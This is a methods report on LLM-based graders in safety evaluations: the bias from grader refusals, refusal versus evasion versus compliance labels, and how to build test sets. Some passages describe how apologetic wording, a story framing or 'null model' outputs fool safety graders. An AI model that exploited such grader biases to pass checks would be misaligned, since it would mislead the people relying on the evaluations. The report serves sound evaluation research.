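Refusals can bias a safety score because graders tend to refuse sensitive material, which includes most of what a safety evaluation is meant to detect. Random refusals would only make the score less precise. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) shows a similar tendency in a different task, rewriting hateful text in neutral language. For almost all the models, the texts they wrongly refused to rewrite were more toxic than the dataset average.

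Suppose a target produces 100 outputs, of which 30 are harmful. The grader refuses to judge half of the harmful ones and makes no other mistakes. It returns 85 verdicts, of which 15 are "harmful". If the program drops the refusals, the reported harmful rate is 15/85, or 17.6%, instead of the true 30%.

In general, let h be the true share of harmful outputs, a the share of harmful outputs on which the grader gives a verdict, and b the same share for harmless outputs. If the verdicts themselves are correct, the reported rate after dropping refusals is

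h · a / (h · a + (1 − h) · b)

In the example, h = 0.3, a = 0.5 and b = 1. When a and b are equal, they cancel and the result is h. A grader that refuses 60% of all outputs regardless of harm therefore gives an unbiased rate, although it needs a larger sample. The grader in the example refuses only 15% of outputs, but its rate is more than 12 points off. Unless the overall refusal rate is very low, it is a poor indicator of the bias.

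Dropping refusals can also reverse a comparison. A second target might produce only 20 harmful outputs in 100, all mild enough for the grader to judge. Its reported rate would be the correct 20%, so it would look worse than the first target, whose rate fell to 17.6% because the grader refused to judge its more extreme outputs. The Manacá evaluation avoided this problem because its grader, Claude, refused to score the same two questions for every model. The comparison was fair, but it covered only the other four questions.

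Refusals can distort a grader's validation in the same way. If a grader refuses to judge 15 of 30 harmful outputs and flags 14 of the rest, its detection rate is 93% when refusals are excluded but 47% across all 30. A team that used it as a filter would let 16 harmful outputs through, or one if the software also blocked refused outputs.

### What to do with the gaps

Counting each refusal as a verdict keeps every output in the average, but the bias depends on which outputs the grader refuses to grade. The table uses the same 30 harmful and 70 harmless outputs, and again assumes that every verdict the grader gives is correct.

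| The grader refuses | Drop refusals | Count as harmless (pass) | Count as harmful (fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the harmful outputs | 17.6% | 15% | 30% |
| Half of the harmful and a fifth of the harmless outputs | 21.1% | 15% | 44% |
| A fifth of each | 30% | 24% | 44% |

Counting refusals as passes gives a harmful rate at or below the true one, and counting them as failures gives a rate at or above it. Dropping refusals can make the rate too high or too low. If a grader mostly refuses to grade harmless outputs, such as medical advice, dropping them makes the target look more harmful than it is.

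Some researchers count missing verdicts as failures to be cautious, which works for judging whether a model is good enough but not for comparing models, because the model whose answers cause more formatting errors loses more points. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) tests medical answers against 30 criteria each and treats a malformed verdict as an unmet criterion. An answer must meet ten criteria to earn any credit on the main measure, so if it meets exactly ten, an unreadable verdict on any of them removes all its credit. *EnigmaForge* raises a similar objection to counting a tested model's refusals as failures, since the ranking then partly measures which models got past a filter.

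How missing verdicts are scored makes little difference when there are few of them. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, excluded unreadable replies. Counting them as wrong would have lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 74.3% to 73.7%.

Retrying is the right response to a technical fault, because such faults have nothing to do with the content of the outputs. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a billing interruption cut off a block of calls to a Llama grader, and a later run recovered the verdicts. Retrying works less well for refusals and unreadable output. The refusals in *HealthBench-Psych* recurred when the researchers sent the same conversations again. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, unreadable output had caused missing scores, and rerunning the graders at a temperature of zero left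 the same scores missing.

If refusals vary between calls, repeating the prompt until the grader returns a verdict can introduce bias. Suppose a grader would call an output harmful in 80% of calls, but a filter blocks three quarters of those responses because they describe the harm. Of 100 calls, 20 return "harmful", 20 return "harmless" and 60 return nothing. The first verdict returned is therefore "harmful" only half of the time.

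Anthropic's older page suggests rephrasing a refused request, and the newer one describes sending it to a fallback model. Rephrasing can change the verdict as well as whether the grader answers, so a team that rewords the prompt should do so for all outputs, not just the refused ones. A fallback model is a different grader with its own error rates. In *HealthBench-Psych*, three graders scored the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.045 below it. Moving an answer from Haiku to Gemini would therefore raise its score by about 0.12 on average. If a panel of graders votes, a refusal also changes which graders' votes are counted.

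A team can avoid some refusals by adjusting the grader's safety filters before an evaluation, as long as it then validates the grader with the new settings. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* distinguishes these adjustable filters from built-in protections that developers can't change, such as those against child exploitation. For material that the built-in protections block, the team needs a model with different restrictions or a human grader.

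Human review is the most direct way to learn what the grader refused, but it is expensive and exposes reviewers to the most disturbing outputs. *AfriGuard* used language models to write unsafe prompts partly to spare its data collectors that exposure. Reviewing a random sample of the refused outputs is enough to estimate the rest.

### Worst-case bounds

A team that knows nothing about the refused outputs can still calculate how much they could matter. Let r be the share of outputs that the grader refuses and p the share that it accepts among the rest. Suppose it would have accepted an unknown share x of the refused ones. Its acceptance rate over all outputs would then have been

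(1 − r) · p + r · x

Since x is between 0 and 1, the rate is between (1 − r) · p and (1 − r) · p + r. If a grader refuses 25% of outputs and accepts 80% of the rest, the rate is between 60% (0.75 × 0.8) and 85% (60% + 25%). The usual report would give 80%, which is close to the top of that range.

The distance between the bounds always equals the refusal rate, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The bounds account only for the verdicts the grader withheld, not for its mistakes or for sampling error. Assuming that the refused outputs are no more acceptable than the others narrows the range to 60% to 80%, because x is then at most 0.8. This assumption is plausible when harmful content triggers the refusals, but less so when the topic does.

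A small human-labelled sample narrows the range much further. Suppose the grader accepts 600 of 1,000 outputs and refuses to grade 250, so the overall acceptance rate could be anywhere from 60% to 85%. People label a random 50 of the refused outputs and accept 30. That suggests that about 150 of the 250 are acceptable, which gives an overall rate of 75%, plus or minus about 3 points from sampling the refused outputs.

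The same calculation works for scores and agreement rates. In the Manacá evaluation, Claude scored four of the six safety questions on a scale of 1 to 10. On those four, the new Manacá model averaged 9.00 and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. Depending on the scores for the other two questions, Manacá's average over all six could be anywhere from 6.33 to 9.33 and Tucano2-qwen's from 6.83 to 9.83, so we can't tell which model would average higher.

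In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4o's harm verdicts agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6's on 92.1% of 369 responses and with Gemini 2.5 Flash's on 89.8% of 400 responses from the same sample. Whatever caused the 31 missing comparisons, agreement with Claude over all 400 would be between 85.0% and 92.8%, depending on how many of the 31 were agreements, so GPT-4o might agree with Gemini more often than with Claude.

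Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated such bounds for Sonnet 4.5's agreement with itself across two wordings of the relevance question. Refusals made 130 of the 500 pairs of calls impossible to compare, so the agreement rate could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%. They argue that a single figure would depend on an assumption that nobody can check.

### What a refusal reveals

A refusal shows that something in the prompt or the response triggered a restriction, but not necessarily the output being graded. A grading prompt usually contains the original question, and Claude's refusals in the Manacá evaluation occurred whatever the six models had answered, so they depended on the question alone. When Google's service blocks a prompt, it does so before the grader produces any response, so the block is not a judgment of the output.

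The form of a question can also affect whether a model refuses. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 *EnigmaForge* questions in formal notation but answered some of those written as prose. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a harmless rewording may decide whether a grader answers, and they propose reporting how often it refuses one wording but not the other. Their published counts imply that this was uncommon for Sonnet 4.5. Its 249 refused calls were spread over 130 pairs, so it must have refused both wordings in 119 pairs and just one wording in the other 11. Its refusals on this task apparently depended much more on the subject than on the wording.

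Provider policy also affects refusals, and it can change with a new model version. The filter blocked 206 of Claude Fable 5's 600 attempts on *EnigmaForge* and 585 of Fable 5.1's. A team that upgrades its grader should measure refusals again before comparing new scores with old ones.

Developers can find what triggered a refusal by calling the grader twice more, first with the original question and a harmless output, then with the refused output and a harmless question. If the grader refuses only the first call, the question triggered the refusal, so the refusal gives no information about the target's answer. If it refuses only the second, the output triggered the refusal but may still be acceptable, because a correct medical answer and a dangerous one can use the same vocabulary.

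Refusals also don't show that the grader's other verdicts are wrong. Of the graders Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, Sonnet 4.5 refused the most relevance prompts, yet its coherence ratings matched the human ones most often, 45.2% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1, as the model being graded, scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 *EnigmaForge* questions that the filter didn't block, several of which were among the hardest in the benchmark.

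## Can the grader tell a refusal from an evasion or a full answer?

A grader often has to decide whether the target refused a request, which is different from the grader itself refusing to grade. Safety evaluations measure how often a target refuses harmful requests, and factuality evaluations distinguish wrong answers from admissions of not knowing. Many responses are neither a refusal nor an answer, though, and a grader that usually recognises refusals can still mistake full answers for evasions.

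### Between refusing and answering

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to steal card data, and the chatbot explains how to protect card data. It hasn't refused, but it hasn't given the requested content either. A chatbot can also give a vague overview, or misread the request and answer something else. Safety researchers therefore need both the non-refusal rate, which is the share of responses that are not refusals, and the compliance rate, which is the share that deliver the harmful content.

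The non-refusal rate can be much higher than the compliance rate. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had a reference grader label 900 responses from one target. The non-refusal rate was 52.0% and the compliance rate was 16.9%, so treating every non-refusal as harmful would overstate the number of harmful responses about threefold. In one group of 100 responses, where the target often garbled the request, the grader labelled 99 as non-refusals and none as compliant.

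In factuality tests, how much a mislabelled response changes the score depends on the scoring rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used a rule equivalent to one point for a correct answer, minus three for a wrong one and zero for an abstention. It compared two ways of identifying abstentions in 1,000 replies from the open model OLMo 3 7B. The model averaged −0.27 points per question with an LLM grader's labels and −0.54 with a rule that looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence, although the same underlying answers were correct in both calculations. The phrase rule counted as answers 143 replies that the LLM grader had counted as abstentions, and most of the underlying answers were wrong.

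### Eight graders and one rubric

Bin Safi's study varied only the grader. Eight graders from five organisations sorted the same responses into four classes: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The two main sets contain 900 responses each, set A from Qwen2.5 7B and set B from Gemma 3 12B. The reference grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose label was the majority result of three calls.

| Grader | A: not refused | A: complied | B: not refused | B: complied |
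|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4% | 1.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.4% | 1.7% | 38.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.4% | 7.1% | 32.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8% | 12.2% | 29.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 52.0% | 16.9% | 28.4% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.7% | 22.0% | 32.6% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.9% | 22.7% | 35.1% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.2% | 24.8% | 34.3% | 18.2% |

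The non-refusal rates span 23 percentage points on set A and 18 on set B. The highest compliance rate is about 25 times the lowest on set A. Llama 3.1 8B never used the compliance class on set B, so the comparison there is with the lowest rate above zero, and the highest is about 22 times that.

These factors exaggerate the contrast between the two rates. On set A, compliance varies about as much as non-refusal in percentage points (23.8 against 23.0), and the compliance factor is so large because the lowest rate is close to zero. The factor is also unstable. On set B, it rose from 22 to 60 when Bin Safi used three calls instead of one for several graders, although no small grader's compliance count changed by more than three responses.

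The reference grader labelled 128 responses in Set B compliant. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of them compliant, marking 96 as evasions and 32 as refusals. It still agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of the 900 responses, because most were refusals. A program that always printed "refusal" would have agreed on 71.6%.

Bin Safi calls this failure adjacent-class collapse because most of the mislabelled responses are compliant ones labelled as evasions, the adjacent class. The next table gives the share of compliant responses that each grader labelled correctly, judged against the reference grader. Set C uses new requests with the same target as set A, and set D uses a third target, Phi-4-mini. Mistral 7B was a further check on the two main sets.

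| Grader | Set A (152 compliant responses) | Set B (128 compliant responses) | Set C (101 compliant responses) | Set D (41 compliant responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9% | 4% | 1% | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35% | 33% | 25% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 0% | not run | not run |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | 47% | not run | not run |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99% | 93% | 97% | 98% |

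The collapse can be partial, as with Llama 3.3 70B, which missed more than half of the compliant responses in set B. It also does not consistently follow model size. The smaller gpt-oss model found slightly more compliance than the much larger one on both main sets, and Bin Safi retracts an earlier claim that the graders rank by size. Small models can also overcount compliance. ALLaM 2 7B labelled 435 responses in set A as compliant, nearly three times as many as the reference grader.

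### The reference grader can be wrong too

Bin Safi does not treat Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels as ground truth. Gemini's three calls disagreed on 12.1% of the responses in set A and 9.9% in set B. Gemini also seems to have been conservative about labelling responses as compliance. In set B, it labelled 35 responses as evasions that Claude Opus 5 and gpt-oss-120b both labelled as compliance.

Human raters also found more compliance than the reference grader did. Four volunteers who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated 99 responses from set A and 89 from set B. They judged whether the target had given the user what they asked for, using six labels: gave, partly gave, sidestepped, refused, nonsense and blank. The sample contained extra responses from the rarer classes, so Bin Safi reweighted the results to represent each full set. The estimated compliance rate was 27.1% on set A and 28.2%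 on set B, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the reference grader on the same responses. The 95% interval for set B is wide, from 19% to 41%.

Different instructions may explain part of this gap. The volunteers were told to choose "gave" even for a brief answer surrounded by warnings, whereas the graders' rubric counted an answer as compliance only if it was actionable and specific. Still, given the human results, the small graders were probably wrong to find almost no compliance.

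The evasive class was much less clear. The volunteers rated 39 responses from set A that the reference grader had labelled evasive:

| Human label | Responses |
|---|---|
| Sidestepped | 16 |
| Gave | 13 |
| Nonsense | 7 |
| Partly gave | 3 |

If "sidestepped" and "partly gave" both count as evasion, people agreed with the reference grader on 48.7% of these responses and on 42.5% of the corresponding ones in set B. If "sidestepped" counts as refusal instead, agreement falls to 7.7% and 17.5%. Pairs of volunteers agreed on 85% of the responses they both rated in set A and 79% in set B, but those figures cover every kind of response, so they don't measure how well people agree on evasive ones.

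The definition of refusal also affects the scores. Claude Opus 5's labels initially gave a non-refusal rate of 42.3% on set A. Bin Safi then ruled that explaining how to prevent a harm counts as evasion, not refusal, which added 8.9 points. A rule for empty responses subtracted 0.8 points, and reconciling labels from separate grading sessions added 8.2. The final rate was 58.7%, while the compliance rate rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%. The reconciliation was not fully blind, because the instructions disclosed which way the earlier labels had leaned.

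### Why a full answer might look like an evasion

Bin Safi suggests that small graders mistake style for substance. The rubric describes evasive responses as drifting into fiction, general overviews or disclaimers without usable harmful detail. It also instructs graders to judge content and ignore form. Some compliant responses also deliver harmful content inside a story or a historical account, so a grader that reacts to style would label them evasive.

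The table combines sets A and B and shows how many compliant responses each grader labelled correctly in three groups. This report names each group after the style Bin Safi associates with it.

| Usual style | Compliant responses | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 41 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 37 |
| Historical account | 108 | 3 | 0 | 40 | 73 | 107 |
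| More direct | 30 | 0 | 8 | 21 | 24 | 30 |

The explanation fits Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B well, since both recognised most of the direct answers and almost none of the stories. It fits Llama 3.1 8B poorly because that model also missed all 30 direct answers, so style can't be its only problem.

Bin Safi did not test this explanation, which would require changing the grader's prompt while keeping the responses the same. One version could remove fiction and overviews from the definition of evasion, and another could let the grader reason before giving its label. The graders that avoided the collapse were either larger or produced reasoning first, so the existing data can't separate the effects of size, reasoning and sensitivity to style. The study also didn't test a simple two-class rubric or graders trained for safety classification. Bin Safi notes that Xie and colleagues (2025) trained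 7B safety graders that matched GPT-4, so small graders need not fail this way.

A very high threshold for using the compliance label could also produce these counts, even if the grader can tell compliant responses from evasive ones. Comparing the probabilities it gives this label for compliant and evasive responses would help to distinguish a high threshold from poor discrimination.

### Apologies and safety verdicts

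Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) provide more direct evidence that wording sways safety graders. In *Safer or Luckier?*, they tested 11 graders, mostly models from 2024, on responses about misinformation, self-harm and three other safety topics. They added an opening sentence in which the chatbot apologised and said it could not answer, then kept the original response in full after it.

In one test, each grader compared a response with its apologetic copy and could call them equally safe. The researchers subtracted the share of verdicts that called the original safer from the share that called the copy safer, so a grader unaffected by the apology would score zero. GPT-4 Turbo scored +97 points, GPT-4o scored +83, and seven others scored between +39 and +76. Command R Plus was almost neutral at −2, while Command R scored −49, meaning it called the original safer more often than the copy. The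 copy contains the same harmful content as the original, though someone might reasonably call it slightly safer because the apology signals disapproval.

The effect was smaller when the graders compared responses from two different models. Adding the apology to every response from one model raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader and by 13 with GPT-4o, but lowered it by 8 with Command R. Swapping the order of the responses had a larger effect with some graders, up to 29 points. Fake citations made responses look slightly less safe to several graders, and a friendly closing sentence made almost no difference.

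These shifts can distort a comparison between targets. If one target often apologises before giving harmful content and another gives it without comment, most of these graders would favour the first. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a grader's agreement with people did not reliably predict its resistance to such wording, and that combining several graders reduced the problem but did not remove it. These results may not hold for newer models. Bin Safi also cites Eiras and colleagues (2025), who found that changing a response's style could shift the share of harmful responses missed by a safety grader by up to 24 percentage points.

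### Checking the label counts

A missing class shows up in the label counts, which cost nothing to publish and need no human labels. Bin Safi's check compares the counts of several graders on the same responses:

1. Count how many responses each grader assigned to each class.
2. Set aside any comparison grader that falls below a competence floor. Its agreement with the reference grader must exceed the share of responses in the reference grader's most common class, which was 47.2% for set A.
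3. For each class, find the second-highest count among the remaining graders.
4. Abstain if the class is too rare, with no comparison grader assigning it to at least 10% of the responses.
5. Otherwise, flag any grader that used the class at most a third as often as the second-highest count.

On set A, the two highest compliance counts were 223 and 204, so the cut-off was 68 (204 divided by 3). The check flagged Llama 3.1 8B (9 compliance labels), Gemma 2 9B (15) and Qwen3 8B (64). Llama 3.3 70B passed with 110.

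The competence floor and the use of the second-highest count protect the check from graders that overuse a class. ALLaM 2 7B agreed with the reference grader on only 40.7% of set A, so the floor excluded it. If its 435 compliance labels had set the standard, the cut-off would have been 145, and the check would have flagged Llama 3.3 70B as well. On set B, Gemma 2 9B raised its evasive count to 334 by labelling compliant responses as evasive. A cut-off of a third of that count would have been 111, and Claude Opus 5, with 114 evasive labels, would only just have passed. Using the second-highest count, 239, lowered the cut-off to 80.

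The check detects only severe collapse. Llama 3.3 70B passed on set B with 67 compliance labels against a cut-off of 55, although it missed more than half of the responses that the reference grader called compliant. On set D, where the highest compliance count was 77 of 900 (8.6%), the check abstained. Three graders had collapsed there too, recognising only 2, 5 and 10 of the 41 compliant responses. Developers of well-protected targets hope for compliance rates below 10%, so the check may often abstain when they need it. It would also miss a collapse that affected all the graders equally.

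A team with only one grader can look at its label counts, but zero compliance labels could mean that the target is safe. Reading a few of the responses labelled evasive would usually show whether the grader is mislabelling compliant ones. Of the 180 responses in set B that Llama 3.1 8B labelled evasive, the reference grader labelled 96 compliant. A random sample of ten would contain about five of those 96 on average, and the chance of it containing none is below 0.1%.

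### High agreement on simpler labels

Studies that use only two or three classes often report very high agreement. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to decide whether target models had fulfilled requests for jokes about social groups. A human expert labelled 1,540 of the responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 96.9% of them (kappa 0.93). Llama 3 70B reached 95.4%.

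Abstention labels can be similarly reliable. On 240 random replies, Moon's LLM grader matched the final human-reviewed labels 97.1% of the time. A rule-based grader, which searched for abstention phrases and matched answers against a list, matched them 83.8% of the time. On 60 replies chosen because the two graders disagreed, the LLM grader was right 86.7% of the time and the rule-based one 10.0%. The random sample came from a single prompt format, so the 97.1% may not apply to other formats.

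These results don't validate a finer set of labels, because merging classes hides any confusion between them. On set B, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's published counts imply about 89% agreement with the reference grader when evasion, compliance and gibberish all count as "not refused". But the model didn't label any of the compliant responses as compliant. It labelled most of them evasive, which the two-class score counts as correct.

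In the humour study, GPT-4o also sorted refusals into four types, depending on whether the target refused outright, suggested another approach, openly substituted a different joke or substituted one without saying so. The reported human check covers only whether the target fulfilled the request, so it doesn't validate these types. Some of the findings rely on them, such as the share of outright refusals when a white speaker asked for a joke about Black people (62.7%) and when the roles were reversed (25.0%).

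Two-class labels can mean different things in different studies. Kim and colleagues count a harmless substitute joke as a refusal because the target did not fulfil the request. Bin Safi would class the same kind of response as an evasion and include it in the non-refusal rate. A grader validated under one definition could therefore give misleading rates under the other, even if it applied the first perfectly.

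Many safety datasets provide little evidence that their labels are reliable. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed 13 sets of requests for malicious code and found none that reported a kappa-style agreement statistic for its refusal labels. Some had other evidence, such as the results of running the code, which can be more informative than agreement between raters. But the refusal rates measured different things, so Young and Moody did not combine them. Before using four classes, a team should collect human-labelled examples of each and report how often the grader confuses each class with the others.

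## How should the test cases be built?

A test set for a grader needs outputs that people have reliably labelled, including enough bad ones to measure how many the grader catches. It also needs controls, because a grader can score well by picking the longer response or the one printed first. A developer can build it in six steps:

1. Write the criterion so that two people working separately would reach the same label.
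2. Collect real outputs from the target, good and bad, and have people label them.
3. Add matched pairs, which differ only in the property being graded.
4. Add cases with trivial answers, such as empty outputs and identical responses.
5. Balance the labels across question wording, length and position.
6. Set aside a final set that nobody uses until the grader's prompt and pass mark are fixed.

Each control detects a different fault:

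| Control | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Matched pair with one defect | The grader can't detect the defect, or its threshold is badly placed |
| Matched pair with one harmless edit | The grader reacts to any change |
| Empty or contentless output | The grader or the surrounding software mishandles missing content |
| Two identical responses | The grader prefers a position, or invents differences |
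| A program that always gives the same verdict | The test set rewards a constant answer |
| A rule that always picks the longer response | Length gives away the label |

### Real cases

Negative cases should be outputs that someone has judged to be bad. Search benchmarks often treat any passage not labelled relevant as a wrong answer, but some of these passages may be relevant ones that nobody read. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoided this problem in their relevance task by using only passages that a human assessor had explicitly rejected. Likewise, an output should not count as a positive case just because no user complained about it.

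Keeping only clear cases makes the test too easy. When Bellibatlu and colleagues had to drop some of their conflicting preference items, they kept the most contested ones first, which left 130 items, 75% of them unanimous. Keeping those with the firmest human majorities first would have left 106 items, 91% of them unanimous.

### Matched pairs

A developer builds a matched pair by taking a good output and introducing one defect, keeping the length, tone and layout the same. In programming feedback, "the loop stops one item too early" could become "the loop stops one item too late". A third version, the decoy, has a harmless edit, such as "the loop ends one item too soon". A grader that rejects both the decoy and the defective version is reacting to something other than the error.

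Pairs also make J easy to calculate. It is the share of pairs in which the grader accepts only the good version minus the share in which it accepts only the defective one. Pairs in which both versions get the same verdict add nothing to J. If the grader accepts only the good version in 30 of 100 pairs, accepts only the defective one in 4, and gives both the same verdict in the other 66, J is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26.

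*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows why test sets need decoys. Four graders checked whether documents were current, using the texts and a record that sometimes had gaps. The gaps made them miss faults. When the graders were warned that the record was incomplete, or when it was given less authority, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the faults they had missed because of the gaps, and Claude caught seven of eight. But these three graders also began raising false alarms on the decoys again, about as often as when they had only the texts. Without decoys, the warning would have looked like a pure improvement. The study had only 24 pairs, too few to rule out small effects.

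### Identical and empty responses

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders prefer one of two identical responses. Dark current is the small current that a light sensor produces even in darkness. The researchers took 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels some responses as better than others. For each prompt, the grader compared the better response with an exact copy and with a worse response of similar length.

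They used two grading prompts. In the neutral one, they asked for the better response and allowed a tie if the two were about equally good. In the strict one, they asked for a tie unless one response had a material advantage.

| Grader | Prompt | Preferences among 102 identical pairs | Picked the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 | 58.8% |
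| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0 | 90.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0 | 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 | 89.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 | 86.8% |

A developer needs to test a grader on both identical and different pairs of responses, because a program that always prints "tie" would pass the identical-pair test without ever picking the better response. Seven of the eight combinations never preferred one of two identical responses, yet their success at picking the better of two different responses ranged from 59% to 91%. Switching from the neutral prompt to the strict one raised Qwen2.5-32B's ties from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons of different responses and cut its wrong choices from 35 to 16. The strict prompt may suit a team for which a wrong choice is worse than a tie.

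Exact copies may also be too easy to recognise. In a smaller study, Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. Llama 3.1 8B had called every pair of identical texts a tie, but none of these. In 58 of the 60 pairs it showed position bias, choosing the same position in both orders. Qwen2.5-14B also almost never declared a tie, but in 27 pairs it chose the same answer in both orders. That preference is not necessarily an error, because answers that meet the same requirements can still differ in quality.

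A team should report results for blank responses separately. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner every time both responses were blank, in 40 comparisons of empty strings and 40 of spaces. Combining these with the 40 ties on ordinary text gives a false-preference rate of 67%, which describes neither kind of input. The 80 blank comparisons also repeated only two prompts. The simplest remedy is to have the software catch blank responses before they reach the grader.

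For a grader that scores one output at a time, the equivalent test cases are an empty string, a copy of the question and a polite sentence with no content. These matter because a target can exploit a grader's biases. Usami and colleagues cite work by Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues (2025), in which "null models" that return the same text to every prompt achieved high win rates.

Running the controls through the whole pipeline also exposes formatting problems. Devstral Small 2 broke the required format by wrapping 211 of 612 verdicts in code formatting. Usami and colleagues reported no accuracy figure for the model.

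### Four errors in JudgeSense

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark, JudgeSense, after reviewers found faults in it, and then found more in the rebuilt version. Four of these errors show what the controls are for:

| Error | Effect | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The correct response always came first | A grader that always answers "A" looks perfect | Score a program that always prints "A" |
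| One template reversed the meaning of "yes" | A grader that is right under both wordings looks inconsistent | Score a perfect answer key under every template |
| The choice of templates gave away the label | A constant answer looks like a preference for certain templates | Count the labels under each template |
| Reused responses had contradictory labels | A consistent grader is marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items | Group the items by identical text and compare their labels |

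The position error made most graders look perfectly consistent, because they answered "A" under every wording. The rebuilt benchmark presents each pair in both orders, so a program that always prints "A" now scores exactly 50%.

The second error was a reversed question. Most templates asked whether a response was accurate, but one asked whether it contained errors, so an accurate response called for "yes" under most templates and "no" under that one. Every grader appeared to change its verdicts at almost the same rate, which suggested that the benchmark was at fault. Reversed questions belong in a separate polarity probe, where the software converts the answers before comparing them.

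The third error arose because the builder cycled through the ten possible pairs of templates in order while alternating correct and incorrect statements. Ten is even, so each pair always got the same label. Listing the pairs in numerical order gives two of the five templates a 75/25 split of labels, which matches the reported skew. Assigning templates at random within each label fixes the problem.

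For the fourth error, the researchers dropped 67 preference comparisons whose labels conflicted with those of other items that used the same text. They also dropped identical summaries with conflicting expert ratings. Before paying for model calls, a developer can run a perfect answer key and several programs that don't read the content on the test cases. The key should score 100%, and the programs should score no better than chance.

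### Balancing length without adding another clue

Human annotators chose the longer response in about 70% of the comparisons available for JudgeSense, so a grader that always picked the longer one would have scored about 70%. Bellibatlu and colleagues balanced the set so that the longer response won in exactly half of the comparisons and the shorter one won in the other half. They first did this by removing items according to how close the human vote was, but this left 16% unanimous votes in one half and 54% in the other, so a grader that was good at close calls would have looked biased about length. They then also matched the two halves on the number of votes and the margin.

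After these corrections, picking the longer response scored 48% on relevance and 51% on preference. Picking the passage that shared more words with the query scored 54%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 60%, so word overlap may still give a small clue to the right answer. In an earlier build, the wrong passages shared more words with the query than the right ones did, so a developer should look for scores well below chance as well as above it.

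Even a small difference in length can reveal which answer is better. Usami and colleagues had graders compare answers that differed in how many of five requirements they met. When that difference was largest, the better answer was four words shorter in all ten tasks, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer would have scored 100%.

### How many cases

If 7.5% of outputs are invalid, as in the study of programming feedback, a random sample of 200 contains only about 15 negative cases. Suppose the grader rejects 12 of them, for a TNR of 80%. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates compatible with that result:

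(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of negative cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the grader rejects 12 of 15 invalid outputs, the interval runs from 55% to 93%, so the grader might miss anywhere from 7% to 45% of such outputs.

| Negative cases | Random outputs needed at 7.5% invalid | 95% interval if the grader rejects 80% |
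|---|---|---|
| 15 | 200 | 55% to 93% |
| 50 | 667 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 1,333 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 5,333 | 76% to 84% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. A perfect result on a small sample proves little, because a grader that rejects 15 out of 15 cases could still have a true rejection rate of 80%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), would wrongly show no uncertainty here.

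The same limits apply to the identical-pair test. Usami and colleagues required evidence that a grader prefers one copy over the other less than 5% of the time. If a grader shows no preference in any of 102 pairs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate is 2.9%. The grader gpt-oss-120b showed a preference in two pairs, which raised the bound to 6.0%, so it failed the test despite an observed rate of 2%. A team that expects no failures needs at least 59 pairs to bring the bound below 5%.

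These calculations assume that the cases are independent. The 250 relevance items in JudgeSense come from only 50 topics, and a grader that misunderstands a topic may fail on all five of its items. Bellibatlu and colleagues recalculated their intervals by resampling whole topics, and the intervals hardly changed. They may change more in other test sets, so each item needs a record of its source.

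### Sampling by verdict

Labelling equal numbers of accepted and rejected outputs finds invalid outputs more cheaply than random sampling, but it distorts the TPR and TNR. Take the lenient grader from the worked example, which accepts 944 of 1,000 outputs and rejects 56. If people label 50 outputs from each group, they will typically find:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 50 accepted outputs | 47 | 3 |
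| 50 rejected outputs | 33 | 17 |

Calculated directly from the sample, the TPR is 47/80, or 59%, and the TNR is 17/20, or 85%. The true rates are 96% and 25%, so the sample makes a very lenient grader look strict. The sample contains most of the grader's rejections but only about one in nineteen of its acceptances, so it overrepresents the invalid outputs that the grader caught.

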